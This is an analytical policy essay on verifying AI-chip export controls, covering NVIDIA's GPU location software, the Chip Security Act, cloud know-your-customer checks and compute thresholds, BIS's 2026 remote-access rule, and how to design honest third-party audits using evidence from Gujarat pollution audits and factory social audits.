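NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, opt-in software for data-centre operators launched in December 2025, works partly on this principle. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling* reports the company's assurance that the software has no "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the customer installs a small program on its servers, which collects basic data about the chips and their machines and sends it to a cloud service managed by NVIDIA. The customer can then produce evidence for BIS. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software assesses location from this data and from communication delays.

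Voluntary tracking mainly attracts owners with nothing to hide. Smugglers don't install the software, and as long as most honest owners don't either, a missing signal doesn't show that a chip was smuggled. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. NVIDIA reports tracking about 100,000 chips. Even if each counted as three H100s, the software would cover little more than 1% of the total.

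In November 2026, NVIDIA decided to require neoclouds outside the US to use the software, which should make a chip's failure to report more informative. *Tom's Hardware*'s "Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia" also reports that cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. This is close to market-based certification, with NVIDIA as both assessor and seller.

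Sellers have a commercial reason to cooperate, but the state creates much of it. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American NVIDIA partner with a hub in Malaysia. The executive said the company would promise to use the software if that helped get its customers approved, apparently referring to the export licence that BIS had just begun to require for Malaysia.

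### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the vote came a week after the Super Micro indictment.

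The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion. Chip makers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached a forbidden user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

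The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. Delay checks would qualify, but so would periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, and that an owner who knows when the auditor is coming can prepare. The alleged Super Micro dummies suggest this is a serious weakness. Under pressure from industry, the department could comply with the law by using announced audits, which a smuggler can fake.

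Industry has disputed whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. But NVIDIA made its own software compulsory for some customers less than three weeks later, which suggests that tracking is possible.

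By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

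### What a certifier could arrange by contract

With only the data centre's permission, a private certifier could carry out on-site inspections, use cameras and video walkthroughs, and require chips to be returned at short notice. The data centre would agree to these checks in exchange for its certificate. Returned chips could go to a commercial laboratory instead of an embassy.

The certifier would need the chip designer's help with anything cryptographic. Only the designer can confirm that a key belongs to a genuine chip or update the firmware so that chips respond to a landmark. NVIDIA could open its system to independent assessors, or keep it for itself and its customers. Without this help, an inspector could only check that a machine turns on and that its label looks right.

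A data centre can show an auditor every chip on its list and leave off the ones it has sold. Similarly, nuclear inspectors' reliance on inspecting facilities in Iraq contributed to their failure to detect a secret weapons programme. To check that the list is complete, a certifier has to compare it with sellers' shipments or customs records. Such a comparison led to the suspicion about Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips.

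Server makers hold some of the necessary records. Bloomberg reported that NVIDIA hardware had turned up in a Shanghai data centre, and Gigabyte then confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia (*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*). The same article reports that Malaysia's trade minister has urged NVIDIA to disclose who buys its chips, so even Malaysia's government seems to lack a full list.

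Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS keep a central register of chips' serial numbers and owners. Chip designers and server makers could set one up themselves without a law requiring it. But the register would include a resale only if the reseller reported it, and resellers who supply prohibited buyers have a reason not to. A private scheme could refuse to certify any data centre whose chips it could not trace back to the factory. That would put pressure on resellers who want to sell to certified sites, but not on those who sell to uncertified buyers in, for example, Shenzhen.

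## Checking who rents compute and what they do with it

Location checks can't show who is renting a chip or what they are using it for, so that evidence has to come mainly from the cloud provider. A cloud provider deals with its customer throughout the rental and can cut off access within minutes, whereas a server maker can't take a machine back after delivery.

### Know-your-customer checks in the cloud

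Banks use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep out money launderers, and a cloud provider can follow much the same steps. It identifies the customer from registration papers and payment details, then traces ownership through each parent company to the one at the top. It also compares the order with what it knows of the customer's business. Because companies change hands, it has to repeat these checks during the rental.

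Suppose a company in Singapore asks to rent 1,000 H100s for 60 days. At US$2 per chip per hour, the bill would be about US$2.9 million. The provider finds that the company is eight months old, employs four people and sells nothing, and that its parent is in the British Virgin Islands, where outsiders usually can't see who owns a company. These facts would fit either a front for a Chinese AI developer or a start-up with foreign investors. The provider can ask who is paying and what the chips are for, but a front company that has prepared its answers can usually respond as an honest start-up would.

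Investigators can trace ownership only as far as the records go, as C4ADS found with Megaspeed. Richer countries do not always have better records. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to a federal register, so a provider in Malaysia may learn little about a customer registered in Delaware. A customer can also identify itself truthfully and still let somebody else use its account.

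Comparing the order with the business helps more in such cases, because a front company has to explain why it needs so many chips as well as who owns it. A customer with a large cluster but no engineers is suspicious, as is one whose users log in from China. (Users can hide their location, so the absence of Chinese logins means little.)

Checking every customer this thoroughly would be expensive and would mostly burden people who rent a few chips for a week. Most proposals therefore set a threshold above which the provider must do more. Raising the threshold spares more harmless customers but lets a dishonest one get more done before anyone looks closely.

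The US government first considered KYC for cloud providers because hackers were renting American servers to launch attacks. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to verify their foreign customers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, applied the idea to AI. They wanted the government to set a threshold covering the developers of the most advanced models and adjust it over time. Providers would keep records on customers above it and report the high-risk ones. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can control how much computing power a customer gets and suspend access at any time.

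In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those training powerful models. President Trump revoked the underlying AI order a year later, before the department had completed the rule. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) sets out a larger role for providers, who would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against violations. Verification is the hardest of these tasks, because providers have to do it without reading customers' data.

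### Counting computation

Providers can measure how much computation a customer has done with a simple formula:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer actually achieves. It is often around 40% in large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. For the customer in Singapore, the calculation is

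(9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (5.2 × 10⁶) × 1,000 ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is twice the 10²⁴ that Trager and colleagues gave as an example licensing threshold for frontier models. The provider knows the chip model, the number of chips and the rental time from its own records. It has to estimate utilisation, perhaps from how much electricity the chips draw, but if it assumed 100% it would overestimate the computation by a factor of only 2.5. The number format adds some uncertainty, since an H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. These errors matter little if the aim is to tell a frontier developer from a university laboratory.

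A customer can keep each provider's count below the threshold by splitting the work among several providers. If the company in Singapore rents 250 chips from each of four providers, each counts about 5 × 10²³ operations, half the threshold. Spreading one training run over four sites is awkward because the chips have to exchange results constantly and the connections between sites are slow. Researchers have developed methods that need far less communication, but it would be easier to rent all 1,000 chips from one provider for 15 days, save the partly trained model and continue at the next. Each provider would again count only a quarter of the operations.

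Banks face a similar problem. American banks must report cash transactions above US$10,000, so some people break large deposits into smaller ones. Doing so to avoid a report is a crime, and a Treasury agency receives reports from all the banks and can combine them. Cloud providers could likewise set up a shared register and report each customer's ultimate parent, the number and type of chips the customer rented, and for how long. The register would add up the rentals for each parent and alert the providers when a total passed the threshold.

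Such a register would catch a customer who splits work among several providers under one name, but not one who uses four front companies with no visible connection. Its totals would be only as accurate as the ownership tracing behind them. Nearly all sizeable providers would also have to join, and they might resist giving competitors a list of their best customers. An independent body could hold the records and give providers only the totals, which would also reduce the risk of breaching competition law.

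BIS avoids part of the problem by counting capacity instead of completed work. Its threshold is 12 million aggregate TPP, and 1,000 H100s come to 15.8 million, so a restricted-country company renting that many exceeds the threshold at every provider, even if it moves to a new one every 15 days. The company can still stay under the threshold by renting 250 chips from each of four unconnected providers, because each then supplies only about 4 million.

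A capacity limit also lets a customer just below the threshold compute for as long as it likes. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. A customer renting 757 H100s, one below the threshold, would use as many chip-hours in about five months. V3 was far behind the best models by late 2026, but it was a capable general-purpose model, which might be enough for a military user.

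### Volume and purpose

Providers count chips and hours to bill customers, so they already have evidence of how much compute each customer uses. Billing doesn't require them to know what a customer is computing, and they usually promise not to look. Customers' code and data can be trade secrets, and some customers encrypt them so that the provider can't read them.

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues proposed that cloud providers infer what customers are doing from information that is not confidential. Training a large model typically keeps many chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them and regular pauses to save progress. Running a finished model for users requires smaller groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with demand. Electricity use and network traffic alone are often enough for a provider to distinguish the two.

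Training has become harder to distinguish from ordinary use since 2024. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt problems and rewarding the successful attempts, so a training run can include long periods that resemble ordinary use. A customer who knew what the provider was looking for could also add pointless traffic or vary the load to disguise training. This would waste expensive chip time, so evasion might at least cost the customer some money.

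Even when traffic patterns correctly identify a workload as training, they don't show whether the model is for translating novels or planning cyberattacks, and one model may do both. Its developer can also decide on a military use after training, and run the model on other machines. Providers therefore rely mainly on customers to tell them the purpose. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's advice to data centres, recommends getting customers to state what they will use the chips for, including any model training. In a certification scheme, such a statement would count only as a declaration.

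The second premise, that assessors can tell compliance from violation, is therefore close to true for the volume of computation at a single provider. When checking end users, assessors can catch careless evaders but not well-prepared ones, and they mostly cannot verify end use.

### The data-centre rule

BIS's November 2026 rule depends mainly on how much compute is supplied and who uses it. Egan and Heim had proposed requiring cloud providers to check their customers, but BIS chose to regulate the supply of hardware. Anyone who knowingly supplies hardware to a data centre that gives restricted-country companies more than 12 million aggregate TPP needs a licence. There is no general exception, and BIS reviews each application case by case.

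National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, but only 223 of NVIDIA's newer B300s. As chips improve, it takes fewer of them to exceed a fixed threshold. The threshold is already lower than the one in BIS's May 2025 guidance, in which BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A cluster of 758 H100s needs roughly 1 megawatt, including cooling.

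Splitting the chips between buildings does not avoid the threshold if the buildings are linked. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital. The rule is less clear about a customer that uses its own software to connect sites run by two unrelated providers. The sites might count as linked, but the providers might not know about each other.

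It is also unclear whether a data centre should add up the access of all restricted-country companies or count each customer group separately. WilmerHale describes the threshold as counting the access that restricted-country companies receive at a data centre, which suggests a single total. Katten, however, advises data centres to track computing power for each customer group. If each group is counted separately, a data centre could serve ten Chinese companies with 700 H100s each without reaching the threshold.

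The rule also covers indirect customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS counts access by a customer from an unrestricted country if that customer trains models for a restricted-country company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. The last condition could apply broadly. If an Australian AI developer rents 1,000 H100s and licenses its model to a Chinese retailer, the rule might cover the data centre it rents from, even though no one in China logs in.

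### What a seller must know

Under Note 3 to the new section of the regulations, a seller that wants to show it did not know of a forbidden use must obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to produce it for BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data centre's customers. National Law Review reports that BIS included control as well as ownership to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

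This makes the KYC checks wider than the licence requirement, which depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Singapore company with a large Chinese minority shareholder might not count as a restricted-country company, but the data centre would still have to record the shareholding. Holland & Knight think BIS may be stretching "ultimate parent" to include control, while Jones Day describe the rule as covering companies owned or controlled by people or firms in restricted countries. A cautious seller will probably use the wider reading.

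If the data centre refuses to provide the information, or can't because, for example, a contract or local privacy law keeps customer names secret, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. An honest data centre in a country with strict secrecy rules could therefore have as much trouble buying chips as one that is hiding a forbidden use.

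A data centre that goes above the threshold after the sale needs its own authorisation, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. BIS can also tell individual companies in writing that they need a licence for particular items or customers.

Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, from 19 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained what happens to a data centre that applies in time but gets no answer. The deadline departs sharply from BIS's earlier guidance, which *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) reported in June. Under that guidance, genuine operators acting within the export rules could keep using chips they already had until further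 notice.

### On either side of the threshold

Suppose a data centre near Osaka has 2,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a games company headquartered in Shenzhen. The data centre has no other customers from restricted countries and no linked sites. At 15,832 TPP per chip, the games company has access to about 11.1 million TPP, just below the threshold. A server maker that wants to sell the data centre another 100 servers must obtain the data centre's KYC information and warn it in writing about changes of use, but needs no licence.

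The games company then asks for 60 more chips. With 760, it would have access to just over 12 million, so the data centre needs authorisation from BIS before agreeing. Any supplier that knows about the plan also needs a licence for its next shipment. As the rule is written, the supplier needs this licence even if the new servers are for Japanese customers, because the test is whether the data centre as a whole is above the threshold. The data centre would be risking its supply of chips for about US$1 million a year, the rent on 60 chips at US$2 an hour each.

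The table adds some variations. Each site has 2,000 H100s except the last, which has 100.

| Chips rented to restricted-country companies | Aggregate TPP | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 at one site | 11.1 million | No |
| 760 at one site | 12.03 million | Yes |
| 400 at each of two linked sites | 12.7 million in total | Yes |
| 400 at each of two unconnected sites | 6.3 million at each | No |
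| 60 of the 100 at a small site | 0.9 million | Yes, on BIS's reading of an older rule |

The last case comes from a restriction that BIS introduced in 2023 on supplying chips "for" restricted-country companies. BIS now interprets it as covering any data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. The restriction has no minimum size, so a small data centre can violate it while staying far below 12 million TPP.

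### The exception for recommender systems

The exception for commercial recommender systems applies only if the data centre provides computing power for nothing else and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. WilmerHale add that a system designed or used to generate new content does not qualify. According to Katten, the supplier's report must name the customer and give the aggregate TPP and the checks performed.

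This part of the rule depends most on purpose, so it is the hardest to check. A provider can confirm that a customer runs a large shopping site or video app and plausibly needs a recommender. But the Chinese companies with the strongest claim to the exception, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, also develop large language models. One of them could use the same chips to run a recommender during the day and train a language model at night. The provider might notice a change in traffic, but some recent recommenders use the same basic design as language models, so the difference may be small.

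BIS has also left unclear how long the exception lasts. Katten notes that the rule's introduction lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days before they need a licence, which conflicts with the exception in the rule's text. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### Does BIS have the authority?

According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power is not an export, and reaffirmed that view in 2014. BIS now calls the new control a logical extension of its existing ones. Its case is strongest for new shipments, because a server maker that sends chips to Osaka is plainly exporting something, and export rules have long depended on what the exporter knows about the end use. It is weaker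 for a data centre that already has its chips and only signs up another tenant. WilmerHale consider it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule, and note that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend US export-control law to cover remote access through the cloud. That support weakened its claim to already have this power, though an agency might reasonably want Congress to confirm a power it thinks it has. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

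Lawyers also object to how BIS interprets its 2023 restriction. BIS says the restriction always covered chips supplied for the benefit of a remote user, and that companies that broke it should report themselves. National Law Review complains that this makes the prohibition retroactive, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier data centres "contestable". The older text gives some support to both sides. It restricts supplying chips "for" a company rather than "to" one, which could include a company that rents them remotely. But the example in BIS's published version is a cloud provider headquartered in China that operates elsewhere, and such a company would normally receive the chips itself.

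BIS (2026) also, unusually, announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. This doesn't make the rule invalid, but officials who did not want it may be slower to enforce it.

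A court may not settle the question soon. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual process for challenging federal rules, so a company would probably have to argue that BIS exceeded its powers altogether. Many companies that depend on BIS for licences would rather not sue it.

### First responses

Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, but law firms are already telling clients how to rewrite their contracts. Katten, for example, recommends that data centres prohibit resale to restricted-country companies and reserve the right to audit, suspend or drop a customer. It also advises lenders to check for export risks before financing a data centre and to make violations a possible ground for default. A data centre that took on a forbidden tenant could then lose its loan as well as its chips, which is how traders would enforce a certification scheme.

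Operators could also follow advice that complies with the rule but weakens it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing power that serves restricted-country customers from the rest. This could make the records clearer, but an operator could also disconnect its sites from one another so that each stays below 12 million TPP. A Chinese company whose work divides easily into smaller jobs would lose little from this.

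Eleven days after the rule took effect, NVIDIA decided to make neoclouds outside the US use its location software. The software helps sellers establish where the chips are, but does not identify who rents them.

BIS has given foreign governments a reason to pay attention too. It will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and has threatened them with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system. Malaysia's trade minister has called for NVIDIA to name its buyers, which would help his government but leave much of the work with the seller. Governments may still push back harder. In May 2025, BIS gave up enforcing its previous worldwide rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, amid protests from industry and American allies.

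### How far sellers become enforcers

Before a sale, the rule gives chip sellers a part in enforcement. A data centre that hides its customers can't simply switch to a supplier that asks fewer questions, because every lawful supplier faces the same presumption of knowledge. This reduces the free-riding that a private scheme would face. The effect depends on the law, because without the presumption, a seller who asked about a buyer's customers would lose business to one who didn't.

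The seller has less leverage after delivery, when the compute provider is responsible for obtaining a licence. National Law Review suggests that suppliers consider whether they could detect changes after delivery, but a supplier's main threat is to refuse the data centre's next order. That threat matters much less to a cloud company that has all the chips it wants than to one that is still growing.

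The duty may also fall on the wrong seller. After several resales, the only company dealing directly with the data centre may be a small reseller with thin margins. That reseller will decide whether the KYC information is good enough, unless the companies further up the supply chain make their customers pass it back to them.

The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States. National Law Review notes that the new control does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips there, because those chips have not been exported. This exemption does not apply to American companies' data centres abroad.

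The most serious weakness is that a seller can satisfy the rule with false documents. Note 3 calls for information about the data centre's checks, but not for an outsider to confirm it. The data centre writes the documents, the seller wants the sale, and neither gains from finding a hidden owner. Insurers under the Russian oil price cap were in a similar position. A chip seller faces somewhat more risk than those insurers did because it must investigate red flags, but carefully prepared documents would contain none.

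An independent auditor could examine a data centre's customer list once and give the result to every supplier. The data centre would then not have to prove itself to each supplier separately, or show its customers' names to companies that may compete with them. But the auditor would have to be willing to fail the data centre that was paying for the audit.

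## Who inspects, who pays, and whether auditors tell the truth

Few firms in the chip trade routinely pay an outsider to look for diversion. A US Senate inquiry found that some large chip makers did not audit all their distributors every year and that others did no routine audits, according to *3rd Party Audit Tactics To Improve Export Control Compliance* (2025), an article from the consulting firm Secretariat. Exporters often rely on end-use certificates, which are only declarations. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) calls them "self-representations".

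An independent auditor could produce better evidence than a form, but it would have to report violations that its clients would pay to hide.

### Export auditors

In March 2026, Grunewald and his colleague Onni Aarne, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed creating a market in for-profit export auditors. Anyone importing AI chips would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditor. The auditor would write an audit plan and, once BIS had approved it, inspect the importer's sites and report any evidence of a violation to BIS. BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its plan.

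An auditor of AI chips would mainly confirm that the declared user still has them. Grunewald's standard method is a random on-site inspection, but auditors could also develop cheaper methods.

The Big Four accounting firms could enter this market, as could manufacturers, start-ups, and inspection companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV, which already test and certify goods. They would compete to provide audits that met BIS's standards most efficiently, so BIS would not have to decide which kind of company was best. Letting manufacturers in seems risky, though, because a chip designer that audited its own customers would have to look for reasons to stop selling to them.

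BIS could make an audit a condition of an export licence, or it could create a licence exception for shipments to importers with an approved auditor. The exception would appeal to importers who want to avoid waiting for a licence. Either way, importers would hire auditors because of the licence requirement. A private scheme would need to give them another reason. NVIDIA or a server maker could require audits in its sales contracts, and a data centre that refused would lose its supplier.

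Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could start the programme in two to five months and that six to fourteen could run it. The auditors would do the travelling. BIS now makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all the goods it controls.

### What 70 inspections a month would find

Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. This would cost about US$2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

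Auditing a million chips would cost US$2.5 million a year, or US$2.50 per chip. At 70 inspections a month, or 840 a year, each inspection would cost about US$3,000. If US$2.5 million is 0.005% of the chips' purchase value, they are worth US$50 billion, or US$50,000 each.

How much protection this buys depends heavily on the size of the site. The calculation below is simple arithmetic from Grunewald's figures, not the working paper's own model. Suppose that auditors draw sites at random in proportion to the number of chips they hold, and that every visit to a site with diverted chips reveals the diversion. Over six months they make 420 visits. If a site is supposed to hold s of the million chips, the chance that they visit it at least once is

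1 − (1 − s ÷ 1,000,000)⁴²⁰

| Chips the site should hold | Chance of a visit within six months |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | Almost 100% |
| 7,100 | 95% |
| 2,400 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 34% |
| 100 | 4% |

The shell company in Malaysia that ordered 2,400 chips would have had about a one in three chance of going six months without an inspection. A site with 1,000 chips would probably not be inspected in that time.

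An average detection rate can hide this. Suppose nine large sites hold 100,000 chips each and 100 small sites hold 1,000 each. Auditors would detect the diversion of a randomly chosen chip about 93% of the time, even though they would miss two-thirds of the small sites, because 90% of the chips are at large sites. But smugglers would presumably divert chips from the small sites.

Auditors could fix much of this without making more visits. In this example, choosing sites in proportion to their chips sends auditors to each large site about 42 times in six months, or more than once a week. If the auditors instead made 36 of their 420 visits to the large sites and 384 to the small ones, choosing at random within each group, every site would have about a 98% chance of a visit.

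The assumption that a visit always reveals diversion is harder to defend. If a visit revealed it only half the time, the 95% chance of detection at a site with 7,100 chips would fall to about 78%. At a site with 100,000 chips, an auditor who checks 22 of them has only a 20% chance of noticing that 1,000 are missing. If large sites were visited less often, each visit would therefore have to be longer and check more chips.

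Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Five times as many inspections would cost US$12.50 per chip per year, or 0.025% of the chip's price. Grunewald treats even the original estimate as an upper bound, because auditors competing for clients would look for cheaper methods. But the cheapest method is to write the report without visiting the site. Importers with something to hide would welcome such a report, and even compliant importers might accept one.

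### The polluters who chose their auditors

Since 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's emissions and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The court had anticipated conflicts of interest. Each audit team must have four members with suitable degrees and must renew its certification every two years. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm may keep a client for at most three consecutive years. The regulator can decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports and void its reports on other plants. It can also close a plant that submits no audit and cut off its water and electricity.

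Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as US$200 to US$300. Plants that admitted paying anything paid about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly US$500. Visiting a typical plant three times and having a laboratory analyse the samples cost more than that, so it seems auditors often did not take all the readings they reported.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. All 473 plants eligible for private audits in two industrial regions took part. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports that 233 of them moved to the new system. The rest carried on as before.

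In the new system, researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent technical agency then repeated some of the readings at the same places in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew each reading had a 20% chance of a re-check, but the visits were unannounced. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

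Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Suspiciously many reports were just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracted less attention than a wide one. Underreporting was especially severe for particulates, or fine dust, where auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when 59% did, according to Michael Greenstone's account in the New York Times, quoted in Ethical Systems' *Ameliorating Conflicts of Interest and Corruption in Auditing*.

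The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Better auditors cannot explain the whole improvement, because some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

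This is unusually direct evidence, since Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions. It also suggests that accreditation is not enough. Gujarat already had certified auditors, limits on how long they could keep a client and the threat of decertification, but the reports were still unreliable. Grunewald's proposal would add BIS approval of audit plans, but the importer would still hire the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat.

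Duflo and colleagues tested the new system as a package, so they cannot say whether re-checks would have been enough if plants had still chosen their auditors. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. But given how little chip audits would cost, copying the whole package seems safer than guessing which parts to leave out.

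### The factories that paid for their audits

The law required the audits in Gujarat. Clothing and electronics brands run a similar system by contract, with private auditors checking working conditions at their suppliers' factories. A private scheme for AI chips would more closely resemble the brands' system.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One of the world's largest social auditing companies had carried them out between 2004 and 2009. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. They also recorded fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training. (So did all-male teams. This may matter less for counting servers than for interviewing factory workers, most of whom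 were women.)

Short and colleagues had no re-checks, so they don't know how many violations there really were. Factories that paid for their own audits could also have been better run. But the analysis compared each factory with itself over time, and brands nearly always decided who would pay. Interviews suggested that a factory's record did not influence that decision. It is therefore more likely that auditors behaved differently depending on who paid, which fits what happened in Gujarat.

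Human Rights Watch collected accounts of this pressure from auditors, who described requests to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in a separate email instead of in the report. A clean report can therefore be misleading even when the auditor found the problem. In 2012, social auditors certified a factory in Pakistan weeks before a fire killed hundreds of its workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits, which the standard prohibited.

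*Monitoring the Monitors* (Short and colleagues, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) reports that auditors with more training in auditing found more violations, while those with higher degrees did not find significantly more. An experienced accountant sent to a data centre would probably need to learn to recognise a dummy server.

*Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) used data from a global clothing brand and found that the brand's own auditors recorded more violations than outside ones. This is weak support for having NVIDIA inspect its own customers, because the commercial relationship is different. A clothing brand buys from the factories it inspects, and a scandal at one of them hurts the brand. NVIDIA sells to the data centres it would inspect. It may also want to avoid a scandal, but it could lose a customer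 over every violation it found. In the chip trade, neither the buyer nor the seller has a strong interest in finding violations, so the rule that the buyer should pay for audits cannot simply be changed to make the seller pay.

### Who assigns, who pays, who re-checks and who is liable

A chip scheme could have its auditors chosen by a body that neither sells chips nor runs data centres. This body would keep a list of accredited auditors, draw one at random for each site and send a different one the next year. Data centres could not pick a lenient auditor, and smugglers would not know in advance whom to bribe.

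The money for audits could come from a charge on each chip at its first sale. If audits cost US$2.50 per chip per year, five years of them would add US$12.50 to the price of a US$50,000 chip. A single designer sells most AI chips, so it could collect most of the charge. The certification body would then pay auditors a fixed fee that covers a proper visit.

Re-checking a fifth of the inspections would add 168 visits a year per million chips and raise the annual cost from US$2.50 to about US$3 per chip. If a re-check always exposes a false report, an auditor who writes one has a 20% chance of getting caught. After five false reports the chance is 67%, and after ten it is 89%. Re-checking works better for chips than for pollution, because emissions vary from day to day, while a chip with a particular serial number is either there or not. The re-check has to come quickly, though, or the owner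 can claim to have moved the chips after the audit.

Any bonus should depend on whether an auditor's findings match the re-check. If auditors earned more for each violation they reported, they would have a reason to invent some. Auditors should also send their reports to the body before the data centre sees them, which would make it harder for the client to have findings removed.

| Decision | Rule | What a private association could do | What needs a regulator |
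|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns | Random draw from an accredited list, with a new auditor each year | Require it in sales contracts | Make it compulsory for data centres whose suppliers are not members |
| Who pays | Central pool, fixed fee | Collect a charge on members' sales | Collect it from every seller |
| Who re-checks | A separate firm, unannounced, with published odds | Hire the firm and withdraw certificates if sites refuse entry | Search a site that no longer wants a certificate |
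| Who is liable | The audit firm and the person who signs | Expel the firm and keep its deposit | Fine the firm and prosecute those who lie |

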